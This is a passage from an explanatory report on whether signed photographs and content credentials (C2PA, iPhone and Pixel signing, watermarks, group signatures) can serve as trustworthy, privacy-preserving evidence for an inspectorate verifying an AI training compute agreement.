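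When recaptures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Jia and colleagues give the standard calculation for detectors of synthetic media, which applies equally well here. Suppose an inspectorate receives 10,000 photographs, of which 1% are recaptures. A detector with the same error rates as Sood and colleagues' would catch about 99 of the 100 recaptures but also flag about 176 of the 9,900 originals, so only 36% of the flagged pictures would be recaptures. The inspectorate could reasonably use the flag to decide which pictures an analyst should examine, but not to dismiss an employee.

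### When the honest picture is flat

All these checks rely on a flat subject being suspicious. That assumption often fails for evidence about AI, because a training run has no visible form. A person can photograph only a log, a chart or a list of jobs, and these are nearly always on a screen.

The employee's second photograph, of the monitor, is a recapture under Liu and colleagues' definition because it shows content on a display. They wouldn't count it as *misleading* if the monitor's frame were visible, because the viewer could see that it was a photograph of a screen. But if the employee moved closer to make the numbers legible and the frame fell outside the picture, a recapture detector couldn't distinguish this honest photograph from a dishonest one. A depth check might pass it, because the text looks flat and is flat. Liu and colleagues concede that, for the same reason, their system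 can't detect a doctored contract.

Vilesov and colleagues note that people have good reasons to photograph flat things such as paintings, murals and documents. They suggest labelling each picture as two-dimensional or three-dimensional and letting the viewer decide whether that is misleading. For the rack photograph, a "two-dimensional" label would expose a fake. The label would not help the inspector judge a picture of the monitor, because an honest picture and a false one would get the same label.

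Even perfect recapture detection would only establish that the monitor was real. The log on it could still be invented, even if every claim up to and including "a real scene" were true.

The inspectorate would do better to study the numbers. Suppose the log shows 10²⁶ operations after 30 days, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ a second. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 96,000 chips. If the hall in the other photograph could hold only 2,000, the two pictures don't show the same run. Such a mismatch is informative whether or not anyone signed the picture, though a match proves little because a careful forger would make the figures agree.

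### Staged rooms, wrong places and selective framing

A real, three-dimensional scene can also be misleading. For example, a set made of empty server cabinets passes a depth check because the cabinets are solid objects.

*RealSeal* (2024) proposes combining depth with motion and heat to judge whether a scene is real or staged. Its example is a running engine, which has a changing heat pattern that a static prop lacks. This method suits servers well because working racks give off a lot of heat and empty ones don't. A forger could put heaters in the cabinets, but that would add cost and require more people to know about the deception. The larger obstacle is that the employee would probably need a separate thermal camera. Liu and colleagues note that the temperature sensors in existing phones have little resolution at a distance.

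Mislabelling a recording is easier than building a set. If the racks stand in a hall that the developer has declared, only the employee's message or caption is false. This may be an innocent mistake, because an employee who works in one building may not know what the company has told the inspectorate about another.

The photographer also chooses what to leave out. A picture of an unfamiliar hall can look incriminating if the frame excludes the inspectorate's own seal on the door. A close view of the monitor might leave out a heading that identifies the run as a simulation. Several pictures of one row from different angles can look like several rows. Cropping a picture later leaves a change that a validator can detect, but pointing the camera elsewhere does not.

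These are old problems, and inspectors can handle them with ordinary questions about what is behind the camera, how the employee knows which hall it is and who else has been there. A signature helps a little, because it stops the employee from quietly replacing the picture after learning which details the inspectors doubt.

### Whom the inspectorate has to trust

The ladder so far depends on the honesty of the maker, the certificate authority and the time-stamping service behind a signature. Apple fills all of these roles in its own scheme. Sony makes the camera, runs the depth check and co-chairs C2PA. Neither arrangement is improper, but a customer who distrusts the company has few other places to get a recording checked.

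Each company is also subject to some state's laws. A government might order a certificate authority to certify a key for its intelligence service, or order a maker to revoke the credentials of an embarrassing photograph. In the first case, a false picture would have a valid signature without anyone stealing a key or finding a flaw, and no validator could detect it. There is no public evidence that this has happened to a camera. But a treaty has to work between governments that suspect each other of such things, and each knows what it could demand of its own companies.

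Vilesov and colleagues write that signing depends on a central authority that all the parties trust, which camera makers would have to create together. This is mostly a problem of organization for news photographs, but it may be impossible for a treaty. If an iPhone photograph were used to accuse a Chinese developer of a violation, China could accept that the signatures are mathematically valid and still refuse to accept the photograph as genuine, because the chain of signatures ends at an American company. The United States could object in the same way to a phone certified in China. Such objections might be pretexts, but they would not be unreasonable.

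How much this matters depends on whom the inspectorate has to convince. To decide whether to ask for a visit, it can use any root of trust that its own experts accept. To prove a violation to the accused government, it needs one that the government accepted before the dispute, such as a camera that both sides have examined.

Two devices with unrelated roots would help somewhat. If the employee photographed the hall with an iPhone and with a Leica M11-P, whose certificates came from the German Federal Printing Office, a forger who relied on official help would need it from two governments. A second iPhone would add much less because it depends on the same company as the first, and Jia and colleagues warn that results that look independent can fail together. More cameras would not help against a staged hall, because each would accurately record the same set.

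### How far should a signature move the inspectorate?

The inspectorate can roughly estimate the probability that a file is genuine using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Every figure below is illustrative. A file is "genuine" if it shows what its sender says it does, so a "forgery" can be a generated picture, a recapture or a staged room.

Suppose that 30% of the files the inspectorate receives are genuine, and that half of those have a valid signature, because many honest employees use older phones. Suppose also that 1% of amateur forgeries have one. A capable state can build sets or defeat devices, so it gets valid signatures on 50% of its forgeries, the same rate as for honest senders. If *f* is the share of forgeries with a valid signature, then the chance that a signed file is genuine is

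(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × *f*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 300 are genuine, and 150 of these are signed. The other 700 are forgeries. If amateurs made all the forgeries, 7 are signed, so 150 of the 157 signed files are genuine. If the state made them all, 350 are signed, so 150 of the 500 signed files are genuine. If the state made one forgery in five, the signed forgeries include 70 from the state and between 5 and 6 from amateurs.

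| Who makes the forgeries | Signed forgeries per 1,000 files | Chance that a signed file is genuine | Chance that an unsigned file is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 7 | 96% | 18% |
| A capable state | 350 | 30% | 30% |
| One in five from the state, the rest from amateurs | 75.6 | 66% | 19% |

If the forgers are amateurs, a signature raises the chance that a file is honest from 30% to 96%. If the forger is the state, a signature doesn't change that chance, because the state's forgeries are signed as often as honest files are. In the mixed case, a few capable forgers make a signature much weaker evidence, because they produce only a fifth of the forgeries but more than nine-tenths of the signed ones.

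The 1% figure for amateurs may be too low, because pointing a signing phone at a television takes no technical skill and more of them may think of it. If one amateur in ten did so, there would be 70 signed forgeries, and the chance that a signed file was genuine would fall from 96% to 68%.

A depth check would undo most of that damage. If it catches 90% of recaptures and wrongly flags 18% of real scenes, close to the results Liu and colleagues got with the low-resolution iPhone data, then 123 of the 150 signed genuine files pass, and so do 7 of the 70 recaptures. A file that passes then has about a 95% chance of being genuine. But if the forger is a state that builds sets, real and staged halls pass at the same rate, and the probability stays at 30%. For pictures of monitors, the check adds almost nothing in either case.

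The inspectorate learns less from a missing signature than from a valid one. When the forgers are amateurs, 150 genuine files and 693 forgeries are unsigned, so an unsigned file has an 18% chance of being genuine, down from 30%. Jia and colleagues write that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved. They are right that missing credentials don't settle the question, but they still count slightly against the file if honest senders often sign and forgers seldom do.

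A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when signing is more common. If only 5% of genuine files had signatures, an unsigned file would have a 29% chance of being genuine, barely below the starting estimate of 30%. If 95% had them, the chance would fall to 2%. As signing spreads, an honest employee with an old phone will therefore look more like a forger. The inspectorate can avoid some of this unfairness by finding out which device took the picture. If the device could never have signed anything, the missing signature is not evidence, and the estimate should stay at 30%. A forger can also claim to own an old phone, so the inspectorate would want to see it.

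## What happens to the credentials when a file is shared or edited?

So far the inspectorate has received the exact file that the camera wrote. If the employee instead posts the rack photograph on a social network and the inspectorate downloads it from there, the manifest will probably be gone, even without an attack, and the picture will be no better supported than an unsigned image. C2PA designed its standard to reveal tampering, but the standard doesn't protect against someone removing the manifest completely. In its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes the metadata as removable by design, because many tools and platforms have legitimate reasons to remove it.

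### How a manifest disappears

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip credentials. They do this in different ways, which affects what an inspector can recover.

In the mildest case, a website deletes every part of a JPEG that it doesn't need to display the picture, perhaps to save space or remove location data. This deletes the manifest but can leave the image data unchanged.

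Re-encoding does more damage. The site unpacks the picture, often shrinks it, and compresses it again. In the four-pixel example, the values 12, 200, 45 and 90 might become 14, 198, 44 and 91. No viewer would notice, but the toy hash changes from 16 to 15, so the hard binding fails even if the site copies the manifest into the new file. Converting a JPEG to another format usually recompresses it too. A screenshot keeps even less, because the phone makes a new file from whatever is on its display.

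Someone checking a shared or edited file may find no manifest or a broken one. Google Cloud warns customers that any change made with a tool that doesn't support C2PA counts as tampering and makes validation fail.

| What happened to the file | Manifest | Hard binding, if someone finds the manifest again | Watermark or fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata removed, image data untouched | Gone | Can still match | Unchanged |
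| Re-encoded, resized or converted | Usually gone | Fails | Often still readable |
| Screenshot | Gone | Fails | Sometimes still readable |
| Cropped or blurred without C2PA | Gone or invalid | Fails | Depends on the size of the edit |

### What the platforms do

Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that a checker can still recover it after the processing a file actually goes through. On social media, the durability of a manifest has been close to zero. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. The test used only one clip, a small sample, but all eight platforms stripped its credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to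 click to see.

Larger tests have instead measured whether platforms label AI-generated content. A platform can read a manifest on upload, show a label and then throw the manifest away, so a good score doesn't mean that anyone can check the file afterward. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit on the same five platforms with more than 200 new files. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

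Much of the inconsistency comes from platforms looking for different signals. IPTC concluded from the March results that Instagram reads an older, unsigned metadata field but not C2PA, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but it recognized only OpenAI's fairly simple manifests, not Google's more complex ones. A platform could presumably miss a camera's manifest in the same way.

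LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and a reader can click it to see which tool signed the file. But IPTC found that the copy LinkedIn displays contains no C2PA data, so the reader has to trust LinkedIn's result. An inspector who saw the rack photograph there with a pin would still have to ask the employee for the original to check the credentials.

Signed pictures are also rare on the open web. An automated crawl for IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* fetched 6,845 images from websites in several countries up to July 1, 2026, and found a manifest in 15 of them, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. The latest signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and Canva, none of which is a camera maker. The crawl can't show how many of the other 6,830 images once had credentials and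 lost them.

Private channels look more promising. Android Authority's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026) reports that Google Messages began displaying Content Credentials for photos, videos and audio in September 2026. They appear only in the Android app, and only if the file still has them on arrival. Google Photos keeps credentials when users share a file through it and, according to Google, adds a signed record when someone crops a picture that already has valid credentials. But Google cautions that the app doesn't always sign or keep credentials offline and doesn't read manifests stored separately from the file.

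The inspectorate can avoid most of this by choosing how files are sent. A channel that delivers files byte for byte keeps their credentials intact (a durability of 1). Since apps change without notice, the inspectorate should test its channel regularly by sending a signed photograph through it and comparing the file's hash before and after.

A California law may help credentials survive when files are shared publicly online. From January 2027, it will require large online platforms to retain, as far as is technically feasible, provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, and to let users inspect it. Young and colleagues worry that the requirement may also cover insecure metadata such as Exif, so platforms could display false dates and locations that anyone could have typed in.

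### Finding a lost manifest again

C2PA allows manifests to be stored outside the files they describe, in databases called *manifest repositories*. If a repository holds a copy of a file's manifest, a checker can look it up using a soft binding, which is a watermark or a fingerprint.

A *watermark* is an identifying number that software hides in a picture by slightly changing its pixels. The repository stores the number with the manifest. A decoder can often read the number even after the picture has been compressed or resized, and use it to look up the manifest.

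A *fingerprint* requires no change to the picture. The repository computes a rough description of the image and stores it with the manifest. For the four-pixel picture, the description could be whether each pixel is darker or brighter than the average. The average of 12, 200, 45 and 90 is 86.75, so the fingerprint is dark, bright, dark, bright. The re-encoded version, 14, 198, 44 and 91, has the same fingerprint, although its hash is different. An unrelated picture with the values 30, 180, 20 and 110 also has the same fingerprint. Real fingerprints are far more detailed, but different pictures can still share one, and pictures of identical server racks seem likely to.

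Who can look up a record depends on the system. IPTC explains that most watermarks are proprietary, because anyone who knows the method can easily reverse-engineer it, and that the databases are expensive to maintain. C2PA requires a validator to query every watermarking system on its approved list. One proposed shortcut would add a second, open watermark that only identifies which company to query. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from a public decoder's results, so owners may also restrict access to their decoders. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes a ledger run by a consortium, so that checking a photograph without metadata wouldn't depend on a commercial platform. The operator of any outside lookup may learn which picture an inspectorate is investigating, as with an online revocation check.

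#### Why Microsoft accepts one and not the other

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude about a file if a secure cloud service had signed it, watermarked it and stored its fingerprint. Of the 60 possible combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

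A watermark can lead a checker to a picture's stored manifest, but the stored hash is needed to prove that the picture is unchanged. If a platform only deleted the metadata, the hash can still match, which restores full assurance. If the platform also recompressed the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash won't match. The checker then knows that the picture probably descends from a signed one, but not what has changed.

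Young and colleagues reject fingerprinting as a route to high confidence, although by that reasoning a fingerprint that led to a manifest with an exactly matching hash should be just as good. Their objections seem mainly practical: fingerprints collide, attackers can manipulate them, a person should review each match, and storing thumbnails for that review gets expensive at scale. They still recommend fingerprints for manual forensic work in high-risk cases. An inspectorate with a few dozen photographs and its own analysts fits that description much better than a social network.

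The camera has to add a watermark before it computes the hard binding, because adding one later changes the pixels. If the employee's camera didn't add a watermark, the only soft binding that can lead back to the original file is a fingerprint, which works only if someone stored the manifest before it was lost.

### Making a real picture look synthetic

Provenance signals can also discredit genuine pictures. Young and colleagues call this a *reversal attack*, and it may suit an accused developer better than forgery. In their main example, someone uses an AI editing tool to make an insignificant change to a real photograph. The tool truthfully records that AI modified the picture and adds its watermark. If a website reduces that record to the label "AI", it misleads readers who assume that any picture edited with AI is false in some way that matters, even though nobody has signed a false statement.

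If the developer did this to a published copy of the rack photograph, a good validator could limit the damage by showing where the edit was, alongside a thumbnail of the original. Readers would see that AI had retouched a patch of floor but not the racks. But the validator needs the full manifest to show this, and the platforms in The Washington Post's test had removed it.

Honest people can cause a milder version of this by accident. Some editing apps record that they changed a picture but not whether they used AI. Google Photos then displays "May have been edited by AI tools", so a photograph that an employee only straightened could get a label that invites suspicion.

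Someone can also cast doubt on a real photograph without altering it, by generating a synthetic near-copy. When a detector correctly identifies the copy as AI-made, people start to doubt the original too. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that it is fake.

A watermark can survive ordinary handling much better than a hash. Nemecek and colleagues tested their check for contradictions between an image's credentials and its watermark. The test images included 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. They counted a watermark as present if the decoder recovered at least 75% of its 256 bits; guessing would recover about half. The check made no mistakes on the damaged images either.

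That durability makes a lone watermark risky to interpret. If a copy of the rack photograph reaches the inspectorate with an AI watermark and no manifest, the picture may be entirely generated or a real photograph that someone edited with AI. The inspectorate would need the original to find out. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

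### Hiding a face or a badge

Some edits are necessary. For example, the inspectorate may want to blur a colleague's badge that is visible beside the racks before showing the picture to other governments. Blurring breaks the hard binding just as a forger's edit would. The inspectorate can deal with this in three ways, which differ mainly in whom the other governments have to trust.

#### Keep the original private

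The inspectorate can lock away the signed file and circulate a blurred copy. This works with any camera and needs no new technology. The other governments have to trust that the inspectorate changed only the badge, unless they can send experts to compare the two versions. If the accused government's experts were allowed to compare them, they would see the badge.

IPTC recommends that news publishers use "clean slate stamping". The publisher removes all existing C2PA data from the picture and signs the published version itself, including only the information it is willing to vouch for. A reader can then confirm that the publisher stands behind the picture but can't trace it to a camera.

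#### Sign the redaction

C2PA's redaction procedure removes statements from a manifest but doesn't remove details from the picture. IPTC warns that many tools don't yet implement the procedure well, which is one reason IPTC gives simpler advice. To hide the badge in the picture, the inspectorate has to sign a new version with an editing program that the other governments then have to trust.

A different kind of signature could remove the need for that trust. The toy camera could hash each of the four pixels separately, mixing in a random number so that nobody can guess the value from the hash, and sign the list of four hashes. To hide the third pixel, the inspectorate deletes the value 45 and its random number but leaves the hash. A checker recomputes the other three hashes, takes the third from the list, and confirms the camera's signature on the whole list. The checker then knows that three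 pixels are original and one is missing.

A real camera would use small tiles instead of single pixels, and the inspectorate would remove the tiles that showed the badge. This would allow cropping and blacking out, but not resizing or changes in brightness. The method also has to be built into the camera, and C2PA's ordinary hard binding covers the bytes of the compressed file, not areas of the picture.

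#### Prove that only permitted edits were made

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a piece of data that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning the secret information behind it. In the toy case, the inspectorate blacks out the third pixel and publishes 12, 200, 0 and 90. The proof must show that the camera signed a picture identical to the published one except for the 0 in third place, without revealing that the original value there was 45.

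The inspectorate's computer writes out the whole calculation, including the hash, the signature check and the edit, as a long list of simple arithmetic steps. It then produces a proof that some set of values, including the secret one, makes every step come out right. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the original or trusting the editing program. Unlike the tile method, this can cover resizing and changes in brightness, because the designers can write any well-defined edit as arithmetic.

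Making the proof takes a lot of computation, though checking it can stay quick. The toy hash needs four multiplications, but a 12-megapixel color photograph contains 36 million values, and a real hash function takes far more steps for each. If the camera signed a JPEG, the proof also has to cover decompressing the data. Proving time therefore depends heavily on the picture's size and the choice of hash. None of the signing cameras and phones described earlier produces such proofs, so the inspectorate would have to supply the software and persuade every government to accept it.

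The proof also doesn't show whether a permitted edit is misleading. If the rules allow cropping, someone could crop the heading "simulation" off the picture of the monitor and still prove that they had only cropped it.

For a few photographs, the best choice is probably to keep the originals and agree in advance on neutral experts who may examine them. Zero-knowledge proofs become more attractive if no such experts exist, which is quite possible between rival governments.

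### Signatures that age

A file's credentials can also stop validating even if nobody edits the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* gives the example of an image from a C2PA pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image validated in January 2025, but a year later the unchanged file failed in two widely used validators, the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify and Adobe's Inspect.

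The white paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates and notes that some signed files became unverifiable within months. US rules require people to keep election records for 22 months and certain financial records for 25 months. Evidence for an agreement on AI training would presumably need to last much longer, since a dispute over one photograph could easily take several years.

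Trusted time-stamps are supposed to prevent this by showing that the camera signed while its certificate was current. IPTC writes that recent versions of C2PA require secure time-stamps, but the white paper describes them as optional, so an inspector can't assume that a file has one. A validator may also reject an old file that has a time-stamp because the validator's maker has dropped an authority from the trust list.

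Signing algorithms can also become insecure over time. Suppose that in 2035 somebody factors 33 and recovers the toy camera's private key. Anyone can then sign any picture as that camera, so the signature 25 on the original picture no longer proves by itself that the picture came from the camera.

An *archival time-stamp* protects against this if the archive obtains it while the old algorithms are still sound. The archive hashes the picture, its signature, its certificates and its first time-stamp together, and gets a new time-stamp on the result from a service that uses a stronger algorithm. If the archive did this in 2028 and the old algorithms failed in 2035, it could show that the signature had existed seven years before anyone could forge it. The archive has to repeat the process before the newer algorithm weakens. A time-stamp obtained after an algorithm has failed can't show that the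 signature is genuine, because a forger could have made it the day before.

It is hard to know when an algorithm has failed. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI shows that researchers can know of a weakness before the public does, though it shows nothing about C2PA signatures in particular. An archive that waits until an algorithm is publicly identified as broken may therefore act too late. Adding a second time-stamp from a service that uses a post-quantum algorithm costs little, and the archive can do this outside C2PA without waiting for the standard to adopt such algorithms.

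### What the recipient has to keep

Because so much can go wrong later, the inspectorate should check the rack photograph on the day it arrives and preserve everything that the check relied on:

- The file exactly as received, in read-only storage, with a hash in a separate log. Staff should work only on copies, because an ordinary photo program may rewrite a file when it saves it.
- The certificates, the authority's answer about revocation, and the trust lists in force that day. A validator in 2031 will have different lists.
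- The validator itself, with its version, settings and full report, so that someone else can repeat the check and get the same result.
- Every time-stamp that came with the file, plus a new one obtained on receipt. If a copy with a later date starts to circulate, the inspectorate can then show that it held the signed file before that date.
- Any manifest recovered from a repository, with its thumbnail, since the company that runs the repository may close it.

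The inspectorate should also ask the employee to keep the original file, along with the signed negative if the picture came from an iPhone in Reference mode. If the copy the inspectorate received lost its manifest on the way, the employee's copy may be the only one anyone can still check.

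## Can the signature reveal who took the picture?

The records that help an inspectorate defend a photograph for years can also help the developer find out who took it. A signature is good evidence partly because it ties the picture to one device, which the maker can investigate and disown if someone has tampered with it. But a phone or camera usually has one owner, so if the developer can work out which device photographed the undeclared racks, it has probably identified the employee who took the picture.

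C2PA certificates name a make of camera, not a person. This protects the photographer less than it seems to, because it may still be possible to trace the signature to a person through other records, as with a license plate.

### Routes from a picture to a person

An investigator could try several routes:

- The same certificate may be on other pictures. If the employee also used the camera for the company newsletter, the developer only has to compare certificates. The sensor-link design by Jang has this weakness, because each device signs with its own unique key.
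- The file may contain a serial number.
- The location and time may fit very few people. In slides on the possible harms of C2PA, WITNESS gives the example of an activist who leaves a location in a signed file by mistake and becomes a target.
- The owner may have registered the camera. Nikon and Sony have used online services to load certificates, so they may be able to connect a certificate to a customer account.
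- Other companies may have records. A certificate authority can list the certificates it issues, and a time-stamping service can log the internet address behind each request. A court or government may demand those records.
- A repository may hold an older manifest. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns that a soft binding can lead from a published copy back to a manifest with information that someone has since redacted.

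The picture itself can also identify the camera, even without a signature. The cells of a sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light. Suppose the third cell of the four-pixel camera always reads 2 too high. Nobody could spot that in one picture, but it would show up in the average of a few hundred, and an analyst could then look for the same excess in the rack photograph. Forensic analysts already match pictures to cameras this way, as *The Birthmark Standard* notes, and hiding the certificate does not prevent it.

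### Google's one-time certificates

Lynch and Hanna warn that if a camera reuses a key, someone could connect a picture that a user posted under a real name with one the user posted anonymously. The Pixel 10 avoids this by never reusing a key or certificate, so comparing the certificates of two photographs shows only that both came from Pixel phones.

The phone also has to get its certificates without naming its owner. Google uses device attestation, which doesn't identify the owner. Requiring users to log in would have given Google's servers a record linking people to certificates. Google says its certificate authority also has a strict policy against logging IP addresses and similar information that could tie a certificate to a user.

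Lynch and Hanna conclude that neither another person nor Google can use the credentials to link a user's pictures. The design supports the claim about other people, but the claim about Google depends on what Google does with its records. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that an authority can always recognize a certificate it issued, even a one-time certificate.

The employee's phone might fetch a batch of 50 certificates, then use one for a picture of the employee's dog, which the employee posts online under their own name, and another for the picture of the racks. The two certificates would look unrelated to an outsider, but if Google had kept a list of the batch, it could tell that the same phone took both pictures.

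A no-logging policy protects past pictures well if Google follows it, because a court can't obtain records that don't exist. But outsiders can't confirm from the phone or the file that Google follows it, and a government might order Google to start logging, perhaps without users ever finding out. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order*, reports on a dispute over a different kind of demand, an order about encrypted data that the UK refused even to confirm. Apple argued before a London tribunal that this secrecy prevents meaningful public discussion.

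### Apple's shared signature

Apple promises that an outside observer can't tell whether two reference images came from the same device. The sensor's own signature stays with the digital negative. Gregory points out that every developed reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't distinguish one iPhone from another.

Apple itself can still link a photo to the sensor that took it. In a passage quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), Apple says that its revocation service has to keep a record of photo IDs and the sensors they came from so that it can revoke all the pictures from a compromised sensor. The public can't see this record, and the service never has access to the image data. Viewers' devices check for revoked pictures against a list stored on the device, so the check doesn't reveal which picture someone is looking at.

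Apple also says that it can revoke fraudulent images without exposing the photographer. This promise concerns what the public learns, since Apple has to know which sensor it is revoking. In his summary, Schneier says that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. That contradicts what Apple promises about outsiders, but it is roughly true of Apple itself.

A government that wanted to identify the employee might be able to follow this record further. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes a privacy disclosure in a test version of the iPhone's software. According to the disclosure, Apple receives sensor data, a hash and the results of the check, but not the raw photo. Apple's general account notice says it retains the serial numbers and other hardware identifiers of its customers' devices. With the ID of the rack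 photograph, a government could presumably ask Apple to identify the sensor, then the phone and then the account holder, and Apple could do so without having seen the photograph.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to an anonymity guarantee that depends on Apple's cloud. Apple usually replies that experts can inspect the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered a different part of that system, the software on Apple's mobile devices, to evaluate its privacy. Even a perfect inspection of the servers might not cover the revocation record, which a separate service seems to hold, so the employee has to rely on Apple's assurance that the record stays private.

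The protection also starts only when Apple develops the picture. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes Apple's warning that an undeveloped photo may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate* describes similar warnings about sharing a photo with all its data and about some transfers by cable. This is awkward for the inspectorate, because its experts would most like to study the undeveloped photo, which is also the file most likely to identify the employee.

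### Signing as one of a group

A signature can show that a trusted camera signed a picture without showing which one. The crudest way to do this is to give 10,000 cameras the same private key, so that a valid signature shows only that one of them made it. But a thief who extracts the key from any one camera can sign as all of them, and the maker can stop this only by revoking all 10,000.

A *group signature* offers the same anonymity without a shared private key:

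1. A group manager, such as the camera maker, arranges for every camera to have a different private key, and publishes one public key for the whole group.
2. A camera signs with its own key, and the inspector checks the signature with the group's public key. The inspector learns that a member signed, but can't tell which member, or whether the same member signed two pictures.
3. The manager keeps an *opening key*, which reveals who made a particular signature. If a forgery turns up, the manager can identify the camera and expel it from the group.

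The opening key makes a compromised camera easy to remove, but anyone who can compel the manager to use it can also find the employee. Apple's system isn't technically a group signature, but its revocation record can be used in much the same way as an opening key. In *The Birthmark Standard*, groups of cameras share tables of keys, so each camera is hidden among a smaller number of others.

Some methods leave out the opening key. Paquin gives the example of a news agency that wants to confirm that a picture came from one of its photographers without being able to tell which, so that nobody can force it to identify the photographer. One such method, BBS, would let an authority sign a set of facts about a camera. For each picture, the camera would create a new proof that it holds such a signature, and neither the inspector nor the authority could trace the proof to a particular camera. The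 current C2PA standard doesn't support BBS.

Paquin's other method starts with an ordinary signed file, which today's cameras could produce. A program then replaces the camera's signature and certificate with a zero-knowledge proof that both were valid and that the certificate came from a trusted authority. Today's validators couldn't read the converted file. Paquin has built prototypes of both methods.

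These methods make it harder to deal with a security breach. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the certificate was valid when the program made the conversion. If the authority revoked that certificate a month later, an inspector couldn't tell from the picture, because the proof hides the certificate's serial number. After a failure like Nikon's, the inspectorate might have to distrust every anonymous picture from that maker.

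The table shows who could link two pictures through their signatures or the identifiers in the files.

| Design | Someone with only the files | The maker or authority | What the employee relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that reuses one certificate | Yes | Yes | Nobody finding a second picture |
| Pixel 10 | No | Yes, if it kept records | Google's no-logging policy |
| iPhone, developed image | No | Yes, through the revocation record | Apple keeping the record private |
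| iPhone, undeveloped negative | Yes, if it includes a serial number | Yes | The recipient's discretion |
| Group signature | No | Yes, with the opening key | The group manager |
| BBS or zero-knowledge proof | No | No | The mathematics and the software |

### The privacy critics and C2PA's replies

WITNESS warns in its slides that C2PA could leave people with fewer ways to publish anonymously or under a pseudonym. It also warns that governments could use C2PA to make journalists identify themselves, or to demand more information about what people post. Gregory later worked on C2PA's own study of potential harms, and C2PA openly acknowledges such risks in its documents. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* considers whether C2PA data might end up in "invasive online identification schemes" and rates the harm "high" on four of five scales.

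*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a report from the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, examines how the C2PA standard handles personal data. A manifest can include a precise location and details about the creator, and an optional *identity assertion* lets a named person or organization attach a verified identity to a file. Redaction protects this information only partly, because according to C2PA's own documents, redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. Kaye and Dixon add that a product can override C2PA's privacy guidance, and that missing credentials can make a file look less trustworthy, so an employee who removes them for safety may lose credibility.

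C2PA replies that it designed the standard for opt-in use, with privacy and human rights in mind. It also distinguishes the specification from the products that companies build with it. Its trust list covers hardware and software, not people, so a photographer can get a trusted signature without giving a name. *Due Diligence Actions* recommends that C2PA lobby for laws that prevent government misuse.

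The reply about names is a good one, and it shows that Apple's criticism of C2PA is too broad. Apple says that C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity, either a device or a person. This is fair for a camera that uses one certificate for years, but not for the Pixel. The opt-in argument is weaker, because the Pixel automatically signs every JPEG from its camera app and California will soon require new devices to embed provenance records by default, so an employee may send a signed file without having chosen to sign it. C2PA also lets makers reuse certificates, so how well the standard protects the employee depends on which camera they bought.

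### Twelve people in a room

All these techniques hide the device, but the developer still knows who can enter the hall. Suppose the rack photograph shows that it was taken between 8:50 and 19:30 on November 10, and the door records list twelve people who went in during those hours. The photographer is almost certainly one of them, so the developer has only twelve people to question, even if a perfect group signature hides the phone among millions of others.

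The number of people who could have taken the picture depends on how precisely the file dates it. In this example, the agreement took effect on November 1, and forty people have been in the hall since the racks arrived.

| What the developer learns about the time | Does it show that the racks were there after November 1? | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 19:30 on November 10 (a later C2PA time-stamp) | No | 40 |
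| Between November 1 and 10 (the inspectorate withholds the rest) | Yes | 25 |
| Between 8:50 and 19:30 on November 10 (iPhone, offline all day) | Yes | 12 |
| 14:02 on November 10 (Pixel) | Yes | 3 |

A more precise time is better evidence. If the developer says that the racks arrived at 16:00 on November 10 with a proper declaration, a photograph contradicts this if it is known to be from 14:02, but not if it could be from any time between 8:50 and 19:30. But the same precision cuts the number of suspects from twelve to three. An iPhone that had stayed online might be nearly as revealing as the Pixel, because it would usually have received a time token within the previous 15 minutes or so.

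Other details can shorten the list of suspects. Only an iPhone 18 Pro or Pro Max can take a reference image, so if four of the twelve own one, the developer has four suspects. The employee also sent a photograph of the monitor. If nine people could have taken it and only two of them are among the twelve, only two suspects remain. One-time certificates don't prevent this, because the two pictures reached the inspectorate together. The developer can make life difficult for everyone on a short list without proving who took the pictures.

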